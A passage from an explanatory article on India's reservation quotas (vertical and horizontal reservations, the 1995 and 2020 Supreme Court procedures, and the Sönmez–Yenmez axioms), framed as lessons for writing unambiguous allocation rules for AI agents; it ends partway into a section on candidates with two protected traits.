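# Stating legally required quota rules to AI agents: lessons from India's reservation system

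## India's reservation rules and what it takes to state them

Reservation is India's system of keeping a share of public jobs and public college seats for groups that have faced discrimination or other disadvantage. It dates from 1950 and covers certain castes and tribes, poorer households, disabled people and, in several states, women and former soldiers. An applicant can belong to more than one of these groups. For three decades courts, recruiters and economists have argued over which post such an applicant should fill, because the answer decides who else gets a job. Anyone who uses a computer program or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to assign posts has to settle the same question in writing.

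### The groups and their shares

Indian law has two kinds of quota. A vertical reservation sets aside a share of posts for a caste-based or economic class, and members of the class who win open posts on merit do not count towards it. A horizontal reservation sets a minimum number of posts for a group such as women or disabled people. Recruiters apply it within each vertical category, and members who win posts on merit count towards the minimum. Sönmez and Yenmez (2022), in *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations*, treat this difference as deliberate. In their account, vertical reservations give historically oppressed groups posts beyond what their scores would earn, while horizontal reservations only ensure that a group gets a minimum number.

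There are four vertical classes. For posts that the central government fills nationwide by open competition, the Department of Personnel & Training's *Compendium of Instructions on Reservation in Appointments in Posts/Services* (2022) lists these shares:

- Scheduled Castes, the castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable: 15%
- Scheduled Tribes: 7.5%
- Other Backward Classes, a large and varied set of castes and communities that the government counts as socially and educationally backward: 27%
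- Economically Weaker Sections, families outside the other three classes with an income below 800,000 rupees a year and little property: 10%

That leaves 40.5% for the open category, the current figure given by Aygün and Turhan (2026) in *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*. The percentages vary with the kind of recruitment. For junior posts that draw mostly local applicants, the department lists 45% for Scheduled Tribes and nothing for Scheduled Castes in Mizoram, and 29% for Scheduled Castes and nothing for Scheduled Tribes in Punjab. A program hard-coded with the national percentages would apply the wrong quotas to these posts in both states.

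A person can claim only one vertical class at a time, but membership of a class can be disputed. Families in the Other Backward Classes who exceed certain limits of income or official rank, known as the "creamy layer", get no reservation, and the government and the courts still disagree about how to decide who belongs to it. In *Union Of India vs Rohith Nathan And Anr Etc* (2026), the government asked the Supreme Court to let it use its older test to finish placing the 2025 civil service recruits. The Court declined to defer its March 2026 ruling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Refuses To Defer OBC Quota Verdict* (2026), but limited the ruling to the parties and did not reopen completed selections.

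Disabled people, one of the horizontal groups, have a 4% quota in central government recruitment. One percentage point each goes to blindness and low vision, to deafness and hearing loss, and to locomotor disability, and the remaining point covers autism, intellectual disability, mental illness and multiple disabilities. States add horizontal groups of their own. Sönmez and Yenmez's *Supplement to "Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations"* (2022) describes a recruitment of more than 4,000 police officers in which Uttar Pradesh reserved 20% of the posts for women, 5% for ex-servicemen and 2% for dependents of freedom fighters. Most institutions divide each horizontal quota among the vertical categories, so a notice lists the number of women's posts separately for the open category, Scheduled Castes and each of the other vertical categories.

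The open category is a set of posts for which anyone may compete, including members of Scheduled Castes, while the general category is the set of applicants who belong to no vertical class, and no posts are set aside for them. Official language often blurs this distinction. In *Vinit Kumar vs State Of U.P. Through Secretary* (2026), a case about the recruitment of 2,974 electrical technicians, the Supreme Court's summary of the facts describes 1,778 posts as "earmarked for candidates belonging to General Category". Taken literally, that would bar a Scheduled Caste applicant from three in five posts even if she had the highest score in the state. Five months earlier, in *The West Bengal State Electricity Transmission Co. Ltd vs. Dipendu Biswas* (2026), the same Court had considered a single unreserved post for an engineer with low vision. Verdictum's *SC/ST/OBC PwD Candidates Equally Entitled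 To Compete For Unreserved PwD Posts* (2026) reports that the Court held that "unreserved" is not a social category and that disabled candidates from every class compete for such a post on merit. In a program, a single filter on one column is enough to wrongly restrict open posts to general-category applicants.

### The judgment of 1992

Nearly everything above goes back to the Supreme Court of India's *Indra Sawhney Etc. Etc vs Union Of India And Others, Etc. Etc* (1992), in which nine judges reviewed the government's plan to reserve 27% of central posts for Other Backward Classes. They allowed it. Article 16(4) of the Constitution lets the state reserve posts for backward classes that it considers underrepresented, and the judges limited such reservations to 50% of posts, barring extraordinary situations such as remote regions whose people live outside the mainstream of national life. With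 the shares for Scheduled Castes and Tribes the total came to 49.5%. (The quota for Economically Weaker Sections dates from 2019 and has a dispute of its own.)

The judges held that members of a Scheduled Caste who succeed in open competition on their own merit "will not be counted against the quota reserved for Scheduled Castes". They also introduced the terms "vertical" and "horizontal" for quotas, and gave a 3% quota for disabled people as an example of a horizontal one. A person selected under that quota goes into the category he belongs to, Scheduled Caste or open competition, "by making necessary adjustments", and the percentages for the backward classes do not change.

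Sönmez and Yenmez draw three principles for vertical quotas from the judgment. Within a class, no one gets a post ahead of someone with a higher score. Posts that members of a class can get without the reservation do not count against the posts reserved for that class. No post stays empty while an eligible applicant remains, unless filling it would violate one of the other two principles.

The clearest early statement of the rule for horizontal quotas came in a 2007 judgment, *Rajesh Kumar Daria*. The judges explained that all the posts reserved for Scheduled Castes remain available even if Scheduled Caste candidates win that many open posts or more. By contrast, women who earn a place on the Scheduled Caste list by their marks count towards the minimum for Scheduled Caste women, and recruiters add more women only if that minimum is not met.

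### Two orders of filling, two lists of winners

With a single protected group, each policy is a procedure of two steps. The over-and-above rule implements a vertical reservation:

1. Give the open posts to the highest-ranked applicants, whatever their group.
2. Give the reserved posts to the highest-ranked group members who do not yet have a post.

The minimum-guarantee rule implements a horizontal one:

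1. Give the reserved posts to the highest-ranked group members.
2. Give the remaining posts to the highest-ranked applicants who do not yet have a post.

Suppose there are four identical posts, two of them reserved, and five applicants.

| Rank | Applicant | In the group? | Over-and-above | Minimum guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asha | yes | open post | reserved post |
| 2 | Bharat | no | open post | open post |
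| 3 | Charu | no | nothing | open post |
| 4 | Dev | yes | reserved post | reserved post |
| 5 | Esha | yes | reserved post | nothing |

Asha gets a job under either rule, but the kind of post she holds changes. Under the over-and-above rule, she takes an open post, which leaves both reserved posts for Dev and Esha, and the group gets three of the four posts. Under the minimum-guarantee rule, she takes a reserved post, Charu gets the open post Asha would have held, and the group gets only its two reserved posts. Whether Charu or Esha gets a job therefore depends only on the order of the steps.

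If Asha withdraws, both rules select the same four people. A programmer who coded the wrong rule would not notice the error if they tested it only on lists where no group member ranked near the top.

Used alone, each rule gives one answer for any list of applicants, provided that ties are broken beforehand, the posts are identical and no one belongs to two protected groups. Aygün and Turhan (2023), in *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India*, proved a stronger result for the over-and-above rule. No other rule meets three conditions taken from Indian law, because together those conditions determine who gets each post. The first gives the open posts to the highest-ranked applicants, whatever their group. The second forbids rejecting a member of a protected group while one of that group's reserved posts is empty, so those posts are filled as long as members remain. The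 third forbids passing over a higher scorer for a lower one from the same group, so the reserved posts go to the group's highest-ranked remaining members.

The minimum-guarantee rule still gives a single result when it covers several groups, as long as no applicant belongs to more than one. A recruiter can then start with either ex-servicemen or women and select the same people. It also matters that the posts are identical, because applicants who care which post they get may prefer a reserved post in one city to an open one in another. Whether someone "would have had" an open post then depends on what she asked for.

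Vertical and horizontal reservations are difficult to apply together because their groups overlap by design. If the groups were separate, recruiters could fill the horizontal posts, then the open ones, then the vertical ones. Suppose there are two open posts, one of them guaranteed to a woman, and one post for Scheduled Castes. A general-category man has the top score, and the highest-scoring woman belongs to a Scheduled Caste. If she takes the open women's post, the Scheduled Caste post can go to another Scheduled Caste candidate, but if she takes the Scheduled Caste post, the women's post goes to a woman with lower marks.

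The 1992 judgment supports counting a Scheduled Caste woman chosen under a horizontal quota toward either the open posts or the Scheduled Caste quota. She has arguably succeeded in open competition, in which case she should not use up her class's quota. But the judgment's sentence about "necessary adjustments" places Scheduled Caste members chosen this way in the Scheduled Caste category. The judges did not explain which adjustments are necessary or who loses a post when recruiters make them. According to Sönmez and Yenmez, no court formally settled what winning an open post "on merit" means alongside horizontal quotas until December 2020.

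### Four ways a stated rule can fail

A specification is the complete statement of a rule that a program or agent acts on. A specification failure is harm caused by what that statement includes or omits, even though everyone followed it. India's reservation system provides examples of four kinds of specification failure.

A rule is *ambiguous* when its words support two readings that select different people. The 2007 judgment gives an example with 19 Scheduled Caste posts, four of them for women. If the 19 best candidates include only two women, recruiters add the next two women and delete the same number of candidates "from the bottom of such list". Suppose one of the original two women ranks nineteenth. Deleting the last two names removes her and leaves three women instead of the required four, while deleting the last two men leaves four. Hardly any human reader would choose the wrong reading,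 because the judges had stated the rule's purpose, but the High Court of Gujarat still specified the last *male* candidates when it wrote out its own procedure in 2020.

A rule is *silent* when nothing in it covers the case. The economists Sönmez and Yenmez wrote that their three principles allow only one rule. Their fellow economists Aygün and Turhan answered with an example in which three applicants compete for one open post and one reserved post. The top scorer is a general-category candidate, and the other two are members of the reserved class. Suppose the open post goes to the better of the two members and the reserved post goes to the other. All three principles hold, because neither member has been passed over within their class, the open post did not reduce the class's quota, and no post is empty. Yet the highest scorer gets no post. The principles omit the requirement that open posts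 go to the highest scorers. Sönmez and Yenmez plainly meant to include it, since their description of the resulting procedure begins with it, and Aygün and Turhan allow that this may well be the reading they had in mind. Readers who know how recruitment works supply the requirement without noticing. Other silences are gaps in the law itself, which background knowledge cannot fill. For example, Aygün and Turhan call the law "completely silent" on whether a disabled woman counts towards one minimum or two.

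Rules are *inconsistent* when no outcome can satisfy all of them. In 2007 the Supreme Court named disabled people, along with women, as a horizontal group, whose members count towards the minimum when they win on merit. The Department of Personnel & Training also calls the disability quota horizontal, but it tells recruiters not to count disabled candidates towards that quota if they were selected without relaxed standards. If Asha, Dev and Esha are the disabled applicants in the table, the disputed post goes to Charu under the 2007 account and to Esha under the department's instruction.

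The conflict has affected real recruitment. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2025), an employer was filling six promotion posts, one of them for a disabled employee. It treated that post as filled because a disabled candidate was already on the list within a vertical quota, so it did not consider another, less senior disabled employee. The Supreme Court has since moved towards the department's view. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Right of Meritorious PwD Candidates to Unreserved Seat* (2025), the Court held in September 2025 that refusing unreserved seats to high-scoring disabled candidates defeats the purpose of the quota, because a lower-scoring disabled candidate then loses the reserved seat. In April 2026 it endorsed the department's policy in *Justice Sunanda Bhandare Foundation versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), after complaining that the government had given no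 clear answer despite several opportunities. A lawyer would probably conclude that the newer and more specific ruling now governs disability while the 2007 account still governs women. That is sensible, but it relies on a rule of precedence that neither document contains. Someone therefore has to add that rule to the specification, because nobody can infer how to count a disabled candidate from the word "horizontal" alone.

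The last kind of faulty rule, and the hardest to catch, is *precise but wrong*. It has one reading and gives one result for every list of applicants, but that result defeats the rule's purpose. The procedure that the Supreme Court laid down in 1995 to close the gap left by *Indra Sawhney* had this fault, and the Court withdrew it in 2020. Sönmez and Yenmez blame the procedure for thousands of lawsuits. Their search of a legal database in October 2021 found 2,128 Supreme Court and High Court cases on horizontal reservation, though that count includes other disputes about these quotas. To find the fault, someone had to run the procedure on a list of applicants and check whether the winners were the people the law was meant to help, since reading the text for gaps or contradictions would not have exposed it.

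This matters more when an agent does the work. A clerk who does not know whether Asha's post is open or reserved can ask a superior, and a colleague may decide the other way, which at least produces a complaint. An agent processing thousands of files will decide every one, probably the same way, unless its instructions specify when to stop and ask. The list it returns will look finished, with a name against each post. Human offices can repeat a mistake just as uniformly, as Indian recruiters did with the 1995 procedure for 25 years, but an agent can complete a whole recruitment before anyone checks a file. Correcting mistakes afterwards is slow and often only partly successful. The technicians' posts in *Vinit Kumar* were advertised in March 2011, and the Supreme Court gave its judgment in September 2026.

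## Women's posts in the open category: the procedure of 1995 and its replacement

For 25 years many Indian recruiters gave the open-category posts reserved for women to general-category women, even when unselected women from Scheduled Castes or Other Backward Classes had higher marks. The practice came from a procedure that the Supreme Court had designed to solve a different problem.

### The procedure and its restriction

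In the Supreme Court of India's *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1995), two judges reviewed admissions to medical colleges in Uttar Pradesh. The state had 746 seats and held 112 of them for horizontal groups such as dependents of freedom fighters. It filled those 112 seats first, and 110 of them came out of the seats for open competition. The judges ruled that the state had used the wrong order and prescribed another:

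1. Fill the open posts with the highest scorers, whatever their class.
2. Fill each vertical class's posts with its highest-scoring remaining members.
3. Count the members of the horizontal group who already have posts.
4. If there are too few, bring in the missing number "against their respective social reservation categories" and delete the same number of other people from those categories.

The Supreme Court judges also advised states to divide each horizontal quota among the vertical categories, a method they called compartmentalised reservation. Recruiters then apply steps 3 and 4 separately to the open posts, the Scheduled Caste posts and so on. The judgment's influence went well beyond medical colleges, and the legal database Indian Kanoon lists 1,021 documents that cite it.

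In *Rajesh Kumar Daria v. Rajasthan Public Service Commission* (2007), a case about magistrates' posts, the Supreme Court of India clarified steps 3 and 4. Of the 59 open posts, 11 were for women, and the 59 highest scorers already included 11 women. The commission took only the top 48, who included the same 11 women, and then added 11 more women. The judges held that it had treated the women's quota as a vertical one, although the 11 women already on the list had filled it.

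Neither judgment dealt with a Scheduled Caste woman whose marks are too low for an open post at step 1 but higher than those of the general-category woman whom step 4 would bring in. Many recruiters and some High Courts decided that her "respective" category was Scheduled Castes, so she could compete only for Scheduled Caste posts and not for the open posts set aside for women. On this reading, a Scheduled Caste woman could take an open post only if her marks won it at step 1.

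Women's quotas are large enough for this restriction to affect many people. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2021) lists quotas of 35% in Bihar, a third in Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat, and 30% in five other states.

### Five applicants for three posts

Sönmez and Yenmez show the restriction's effects in an example with five applicants, two open posts and one post for a vertical class, here Scheduled Castes. One open post is for a woman. The Scheduled Caste post has no women's minimum.

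| Rank | Applicant | 1995 procedure | 1995 procedure, if Kavita hides her caste | Replacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gopal, general-category man | open post | open post | open post |
| 2 | Hari, general-category man | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 3 | Jatin, Scheduled Caste man | Scheduled Caste post | Scheduled Caste post | Scheduled Caste post |
| 4 | Kavita, Scheduled Caste woman | nothing | open women's post | open women's post |
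| 5 | Lata, general-category woman | open women's post | nothing | nothing |

Under the 1995 procedure, Gopal and Hari first take the two open posts and Jatin takes the Scheduled Caste post. The open list then has no woman. Kavita is the highest-ranked woman, but the recruiter may consider only general-category women, so Lata replaces Hari.

Hari has no good complaint, because Lata got a post ahead of him to meet the women's minimum. Kavita does, because she has higher marks than Lata and would have filled the same minimum. Economists say a rejected applicant has justified envy when she outranks a selected one for a post she is eligible for and no quota explains the choice. Kavita belongs to a disadvantaged class, and she was denied a post because of a policy meant to help such classes.

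The other fault is that Kavita would have been better off hiding her caste. Indian applicants do not have to declare a class. If she had applied as a general-category candidate, she would have been the highest-ranked woman in the restricted pool and won the open post. A rule is incentive compatible if no applicant can lose a post by declaring a class or trait, and the 1995 procedure does not meet this condition. Sönmez and Yenmez credit the economists Aygün and Bó with formulating both conditions, in a study of Brazilian university admissions.

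Hiding one's caste often failed, because surnames often indicate caste and school certificates may state it. Sönmez and Yenmez describe a 2017 case in which two people applied to Maharashtra's state electricity company without declaring their class. The employer asked for their school-leaving certificates, found their class on them and refused to consider them for the open posts under a horizontal quota. The Bombay High Court dismissed their petition. That same year, a senior Maharashtra official instructed recruiters not to recommend a reserved-class woman for an open post, even if she had applied as an open-category candidate.

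Declaring a class could also leave an applicant with nothing. One woman in Maharashtra declared her class when three posts were reserved for it. Those posts were withdrawn after she applied, but the state's administrative tribunal still refused to let her use the horizontal quota for open posts.

The repair is a small change to which applicants are considered for the open posts. In the notation of Sönmez and Yenmez, slightly simplified, the old procedure fills these posts with mg(M ∪ G), and the replacement fills them with mg(I). Here mg is the minimum-guarantee rule, which fills the guaranteed posts first. G is the set of general-category applicants, M is the set of reserved-class applicants whose marks alone would win them an open post, and I is the set of all applicants. Each class's posts then go to its remaining members by the same rule. Sönmez and Yenmez call the replacement the two-step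 minimum-guarantee rule.

They prove that every general-category applicant whom the new rule selects would also have won a post under the old one. The reserved classes together get at least as many posts as before, provided that each class has at least as many applicants as there are open posts and its own reserved posts combined.

The result is different when a small recruitment has too few applicants. If Jatin had not applied, the old procedure would have given Lata the open women's post and Kavita the Scheduled Caste post. Under the new rule, Kavita would take the open post and the Scheduled Caste post would stay empty, so Lata would lose a job and no one from the Scheduled Castes would gain one in that round.

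### High Courts on both sides

The 2,128 higher-court cases that Sönmez and Yenmez counted include other disputes, so individual judgments are better evidence of the damage this restriction did. In March 2013 the Rajasthan High Court decided 120 petitions together, over posts for teachers, headmasters, pharmacists and others. The state had been letting reserved-class women compete for open women's posts. The court told it to stop and use the Supreme Court's procedure.

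Uttar Pradesh received a similar order in 2016 over the recruitment of more than 4,000 police officers. Only 19 women had won open posts on their marks. There were fewer women available than open posts held for women, so the recruitment board selected them all and gave each an open post, whatever her class. That left the Scheduled Caste and Other Backward Class posts to the men of those classes. Twenty-five petitioners sued, arguing that the board had deliberately kept better-qualified candidates out of the open category to serve an "unwritten agenda" of helping the reserved classes. The Allahabad High Court agreed, and the judge wrote that the state and the board had "played fraud on the principles enshrined in the Constitution". The state appealed and lost.

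Yet the replacement rule would have produced the same list of women as the state did. If fewer women are available than the open posts guaranteed to them, the minimum-guarantee rule gives each of them an open post before anyone looks at the class lists. Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh were both using a better procedure when courts ordered them to drop it.

Other rulings reached the opposite conclusion, sometimes in the same court. The table draws on the cases that Sönmez and Yenmez collected and adds a 2019 ruling from Madhya Pradesh that the Supreme Court later discussed.

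| High Court | Date and case | Could reserved-class candidates take open posts held for a horizontal group? |
|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | August 2012, *Arpita Sahu* | no |
| Rajasthan | March 2013, *Rajeshwari* | no |
| Rajasthan | July 2013, *Megha Shetty* | yes |
| Bombay | March 2016, *Asha Ramnath Gholap* | yes |
| Allahabad | March and July 2016, *Ashish Kumar Pandey* | no |
| Bombay | March 2017, *Rajani Khobragade* | no |
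| Madhya Pradesh | October 2017, *Uday Sisode* | yes |
| Madhya Pradesh | 2019, *Uday Sisode* | no |

In *Megha Shetty*, a general-category woman objected that eight women from Other Backward Classes had taken women's posts in the open category. She was 184th on the merit list, and all eight ranked 125th or better. The judges saw no grounds for her complaint. Sönmez and Yenmez call the ruling a legal error because, in their view, the Supreme Court's procedure entitled her to a post ahead of the women with higher marks. They add that many judges found it hard to believe the Court could have mandated such a result.

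The lawyers and judges who defended the restriction had a reasonable argument from the wording of earlier judgments. The 1995 judgment referred to "respective" categories. The 2007 judges added that the principle for vertical quotas, under which a reserved-class candidate may win an open post on merit, "will not apply to horizontal (special) reservations". The Allahabad judges concluded that a candidate may migrate from a reserved post to an open one when recruiters fill the vertical quotas, but not when they adjust the list for women. They also feared that the state's method would take the reserved classes past the 50% limit on reservations. This argument is weak, because the limit applies to posts set aside for a class, and candidates who win open posts on merit do not count against their class's share.

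Uttar Pradesh's Advocate General told the Allahabad High Court in 2016 that open posts are open to everyone on merit and that women are one group, whom the state may not divide by caste. Otherwise, he said, the state would be reserving posts for the upper castes. The judge called this argument "malicious and motivated". Maharashtra's Advocate General argued similarly in 2019 that the open category is only what remains after the state has taken out the reserved posts, so no one can be outside it.

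Reserved-class women compared themselves with the men of their own classes. A Scheduled Caste man with high enough marks could take an open post, but a Scheduled Caste woman had to stay on her class's list even if she had higher marks than the last woman in the open category. In *Asha Ramnath Gholap* the petitioner was a Scheduled Caste pharmacist who had outscored two women in open posts. The Bombay judges ruled for her and wrote that there "cannot be two interpretations of the words `open category'". The restriction depended on two interpretations, since "open" meant everyone at step 1 and the general category at step 4.

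### The judgment of December 2020

Three judges of the Supreme Court of India heard the dispute in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020). In 2013 the state had set out to recruit 41,610 police constables. After several rounds of litigation, 3,295 posts were still vacant in 2019, and the Court ordered the state to fill them. To meet the women's minimum in the open category, the state appointed 188 general-category women, the last of them with 274.8928 marks. Sonam Tomar, a woman from the Other Backward Classes, had 276.5949. Twenty-one women from those classes who came to the Court had more marks than the last appointee, but the state had not considered any of them for these posts.

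It had treated men differently, giving an open post to every man from a reserved class who beat the open category's male cut-off of 313.616. The state's lawyers replied that women from Other Backward Classes already had more than their own quota, and that the Allahabad judgment of 2016 bound the state. The state was now defending a rule it had argued against four years earlier, when the High Court imposed it anyway.

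The High Courts had split on whether reserved-class women may compete for open women's posts. Rajasthan, Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat allowed it, which the judges called the "first view", while Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh did not, which they called the "second view". The Court adopted the first view and rejected the second as irrational. A reservation means that a general-category candidate may lose a reserved post to someone with lower marks. But the judges wrote that the reverse "can never be true", since letting a reserved-class candidate lose an open post to a general-category candidate with lower marks would turn the open posts into a reservation for people outside the protected classes.

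They also dealt with the two sentences on which the second view relied. They read the 1995 sentence as concerning adjustments within a class's own posts, not as keeping better-qualified reserved-class candidates out of the open category. They read the 2007 sentence as only correcting a commission that had refused to count women selected on merit. This second reading is convincing, because the commission had made that mistake. Their reading of the 1995 sentence is generous, because the judges of 1995 told recruiters to place horizontal candidates in "their respective social reservation categories" and gave no sign that a Scheduled Caste woman's category might be the open one.

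In a concurring opinion, Justice Ravindra Bhat pointed to another consequence of the restriction. If women take 40% or 50% of the top places, confining reserved-class women to their own lists would hold their numbers down to the quota, turning a minimum for women into a maximum.

The law professor Puneeth calls the rejected policy "reverse reservation". He cites survey figures from 2004–05 in which Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes made up 69.16% of the population. If they could compete only for reserved posts, he calculates, they would share half of all posts, and the remaining 30.84% of the population would get the other half. This calculation describes what would happen if the whole open category were closed to reserved classes, as some opponents of reservation demand. It overstates the effect of the 1995 procedure, which closed only the open posts held for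 horizontal groups. In the constables' case, 3,550 of the 20,804 open posts were for women.

The judges let the 188 women stay, although the logical remedy was to cancel the selection and run it again, because the women had already trained and started work and the state had vacancies. They ordered the state to offer a constable's job to every woman from the Other Backward Classes with more than 274.8928 marks. Her seniority and pay would count only from her appointment, seven years after the recruitment began. The Scheduled Caste women who had joined the case got nothing, because none of them had scored above the cut-off. The judgment gives the last appointee's marks as 274.8928 in some paragraphs and 274.8298 in others, so anyone writing a program to carry out the order would have to settle which figure applies. A woman with 274.85 marks would qualify only under the lower one.

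### The steps from Gujarat

The Supreme Court left the choice of procedure to the authorities, but it endorsed one that the Gujarat High Court had written four months earlier in *Tamannaben Ashokbhai Desai v. Shital Amrutlal Nishar*. That court used an example with 100 posts, of which 51 were open and 12 were for Scheduled Castes. Women had a third of the posts in each category, which came to 17 open posts and four Scheduled Caste posts. In shortened form, the steps are:

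1. List at least 100 qualified candidates from all classes in order of merit.
2. Take the first 51 for the open posts.
3. Count the women among them. If there are only 10, delete the last seven men, go down the list from position 52 and add the first seven women of any class. Lock the open list.
4. List 12 Scheduled Caste candidates from those after position 51, together with any Scheduled Caste men deleted in step 3.
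5. Check that this list has four women. If it has two, delete the last two men and add the next two Scheduled Caste women. If there are not enough women, use Scheduled Caste men. If there are not enough men either, carry the posts forward to the next recruitment, unless a rule allows their conversion to open posts. Lock the list.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for Scheduled Tribes.
7. Repeat them for Other Backward Classes.

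The words "of any class" in step 3 remove the restriction. The court's phrase is "category does not matter". Under these steps, a Scheduled Caste man who loses an open post to a woman returns to his class's list and competes there.

The steps still rely on the reader in one case, when a Scheduled Caste woman moves to an open post in step 3. She comes from below position 51 on the original list, and step 4 sends the official back to that part of the list for Scheduled Caste candidates, but no step removes her name. A clerk would skip her, but a program that followed step 4 literally could give her a second post and leave another candidate without one. Sönmez and Yenmez's formula avoids this by removing everyone who holds an open post before selecting candidates from the reserved classes.

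The Supreme Court of India also gave a worked example, and the Gujarat steps do not produce the same result. In the example, 15 of the 50 open posts are for women, but only 11 of the top 50 candidates are women, so four more women are needed. The best general-category women outside the top 50 are at positions 52, 64, 87 and 88. A Scheduled Caste woman at position 86 loses her Scheduled Caste post because two Scheduled Caste men move back from the open list to the Scheduled Caste list. Under the second view, the women at 87 and 88 would get open posts and she would get nothing. The judges concluded that she should replace the woman at 88.

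However, the illustration also has five other Scheduled Caste women between positions 51 and 79. With the women at 52 and 64, that makes at least seven women ahead of position 80. The Gujarat steps would take the four best of them, so the woman at 87 would get no post. The judges partly recognised this, noting that the illustration covered only one possibility and that a better-ranked Scheduled Tribe woman would also have to move to an open post. Still, an agent given both the illustration and the steps would have instructions that lead to different selections.

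### Four conditions that leave one rule

Sönmez and Yenmez took a different approach and asked what every lawful list must look like, however the recruiter arrives at it. They call each such requirement an axiom. Stating the four axioms exactly takes some notation:

- C(v) is the set of people selected for the posts in category v, and q(v) is the number of those posts. The open category is o.
- s(i) is applicant i's marks.
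- n(v, S) is the number of guaranteed posts in category v that a set of people S can fill. For each trait, take the number of people in S who have it or the number of posts guaranteed to it, whichever is smaller, and add the results. If one post is guaranteed to a woman, a list with three women scores 1 and a list with none scores 0.
- C(v) + j is the list with person j added, and C(v) − i + j is the list with i replaced by j.

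The axioms are:

1. Non-wastefulness: no post stays empty while an eligible applicant has none. If C(v) has fewer than q(v) members, no applicant without a post is eligible for v.
2. Maximal accommodation of horizontal reservations: no one who was left out could have filled another guaranteed post. For every applicant j who is eligible for v and has no post, n(v, C(v) + j) = n(v, C(v)).
3. No justified envy: a lower scorer may have a post ahead of a higher scorer only if a guarantee requires it. If i is in C(v), j is eligible for v and has no post, and s(j) > s(i), then n(v, C(v) − i + j) < n(v, C(v)).
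4. Compliance with vertical reservations: a person uses a class's post only if she has no claim to an open one. If i holds a class's post, then every open post is filled, and n(o, C(o) + i) = n(o, C(o)). In addition, n(o, C(o) − j + i) < n(o, C(o)) for every j in C(o) with s(j) < s(i).

The 1995 procedure can break the second, third and fourth axioms, and small changes to the five-applicant example show each failure separately. With all five applicants, the list breaks only the third axiom. Replacing Lata with Kavita would still fill one guarantee, so nothing justifies giving Lata the post.

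If Lata does not apply, the restricted pool has no women, so Gopal and Hari keep both open posts, Jatin takes the Scheduled Caste post and Kavita again gets no post. Everyone with a post outranks her, so there is no justified envy. But the post guaranteed to a woman goes to a man while a qualified woman is available, which breaks the second axiom.

The example for the fourth brings Lata back, removes Jatin and adds Mohan, a Scheduled Caste man who ranks last. The old procedure gives Lata the open women's post and Kavita the Scheduled Caste post. This creates no justified envy, because Lata holds her post ahead of the higher-scoring Hari under the women's minimum, and Mohan ranks below everyone selected. But Kavita had a better claim than Lata to the open post, and Mohan has no job because the procedure gave Kavita the Scheduled Caste post instead. A recruiter who checked only for justified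 envy would have approved both of these lists.

When no one has more than one trait, the two-step minimum-guarantee rule is the only choice rule that satisfies all four axioms. In any list that satisfies them, a person without an open post either has no post or holds a class's post. The second and third axioms apply to people with no post, and the fourth imposes the same two requirements on people who hold a class's post. So no one outside the open list could fill another of its guarantees, and no one could replace a lower scorer on it without leaving a guarantee unfilled.

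The women on the open list must therefore be the highest-scoring women among all applicants, since otherwise a higher-scoring woman could replace a lower-scoring one and the guarantee would still be met. The same is true of every other trait. Anyone on the list who is not needed to meet a guarantee must outrank everyone outside it. Only the list that the minimum-guarantee rule produces from all applicants meets these conditions. Once the open list is fixed, the first three axioms determine each class's list in the same way.

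The rule is also incentive compatible. Under it, the recruiter fills the open posts without looking at anyone's class, so declaring a class cannot hurt an applicant's chances for those posts and gives her another chance afterwards.

Sönmez and Yenmez conclude that *Saurav Yadav* implicitly made the rule compulsory, at least where no applicant has two traits. The judges said that authorities could choose their own procedure, but any procedure that meets all four requirements will select the same people for the same categories of post. Their conclusion depends on whether the Court imposed all four. The first goes back to *Indra Sawhney*, and the third is the main holding of the 2020 judgment. The fourth, in its full strength, has less support. It rests chiefly on the judges' remark that a Scheduled Tribe woman who qualifies for an open women's post "must be shifted" to it. The remark is a single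 sentence about a hypothetical case, but it is hard to read any other way.

Checking the instructions against the axioms would have revealed a fault that better drafting did not. In 2019 the Allahabad High Court approved numbered instructions for the constables' recruitment. Under step 4.1, officials had to count the general-category dependents of freedom fighters on the open list. If there were fewer than 383, they had to add more, "Only candidates not belonging to OBC, SC & ST category", and remove the same number of people from the bottom of the list. The step was much clearer than the Supreme Court's paragraph of 1995, but it was still unlawful. It was even stricter than the procedure that Sönmez and Yenmez describe, because a reserved-class dependent who had won an open post on marks did not count towards the 383.

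The Supreme Court and the two economists disagree about where the original mistake lay. For the Court, the High Courts had misread an earlier judgment, while Sönmez and Yenmez consider the procedure itself defective. Either way, officials who followed step 4.1 had nothing left to interpret, and an AI agent with the same instruction would have no reason to ask a question. Checking the list of winners against the third axiom could expose the fault. (The later section on checking an allocation uses the axioms in this way.)

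Courts and litigants kept using the old argument for a while after the judgment. In December 2021, the Supreme Court corrected the Madhya Pradesh High Court again in *Sadhana Singh Dangi v. Pinki Asati*, repeating that reserved-class candidates can claim open posts on merit whether the quota is vertical or horizontal. In *Lovely Niranjan v. Rajmata Vijayaraje Scindia Krishi Vishwavidhyalaya* (2022), a general-category engineer who had applied for an agricultural university post advertised in January 2012 still argued before the same High Court that horizontal reservation allows no migration between categories. This time the High Court followed the Supreme Court and rejected her argument.

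None of these rulings covers applicants who qualify under two minimums. A disabled woman could count toward the minimum for women or the one for disabled people, and the Gujarat steps cover only women, so a recruiter cannot use them to decide which to choose.

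## Candidates with two protected traits: which quota do they fill?

Suppose a recruiter has two posts and must give at least one to a woman and at least one to a disabled person. The applicant with the highest marks, Nisha, is a disabled woman. If she counts toward both quotas, the other post goes to the applicant with the next highest marks. If she counts toward only one, the recruiter must give the other post to another woman or another disabled person, who may have much lower marks.

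Indian law doesn't specify which quota these candidates fill, so recruiters have had to decide for themselves. Aygün and Turhan (2020) report in *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* that recruiters have filled horizontal quotas in different orders, which has caused widespread confusion and many court cases.

### Two ways of counting

Under one-to-all counting, a selected person fills the minimum for every trait she has. Under one-to-one counting, she fills the minimum for only one of them. Aygün and Turhan define both exactly. In slightly simplified notation:

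- A is the set of applicants for the posts in one vertical category, and A(t) is the set of those with trait t.
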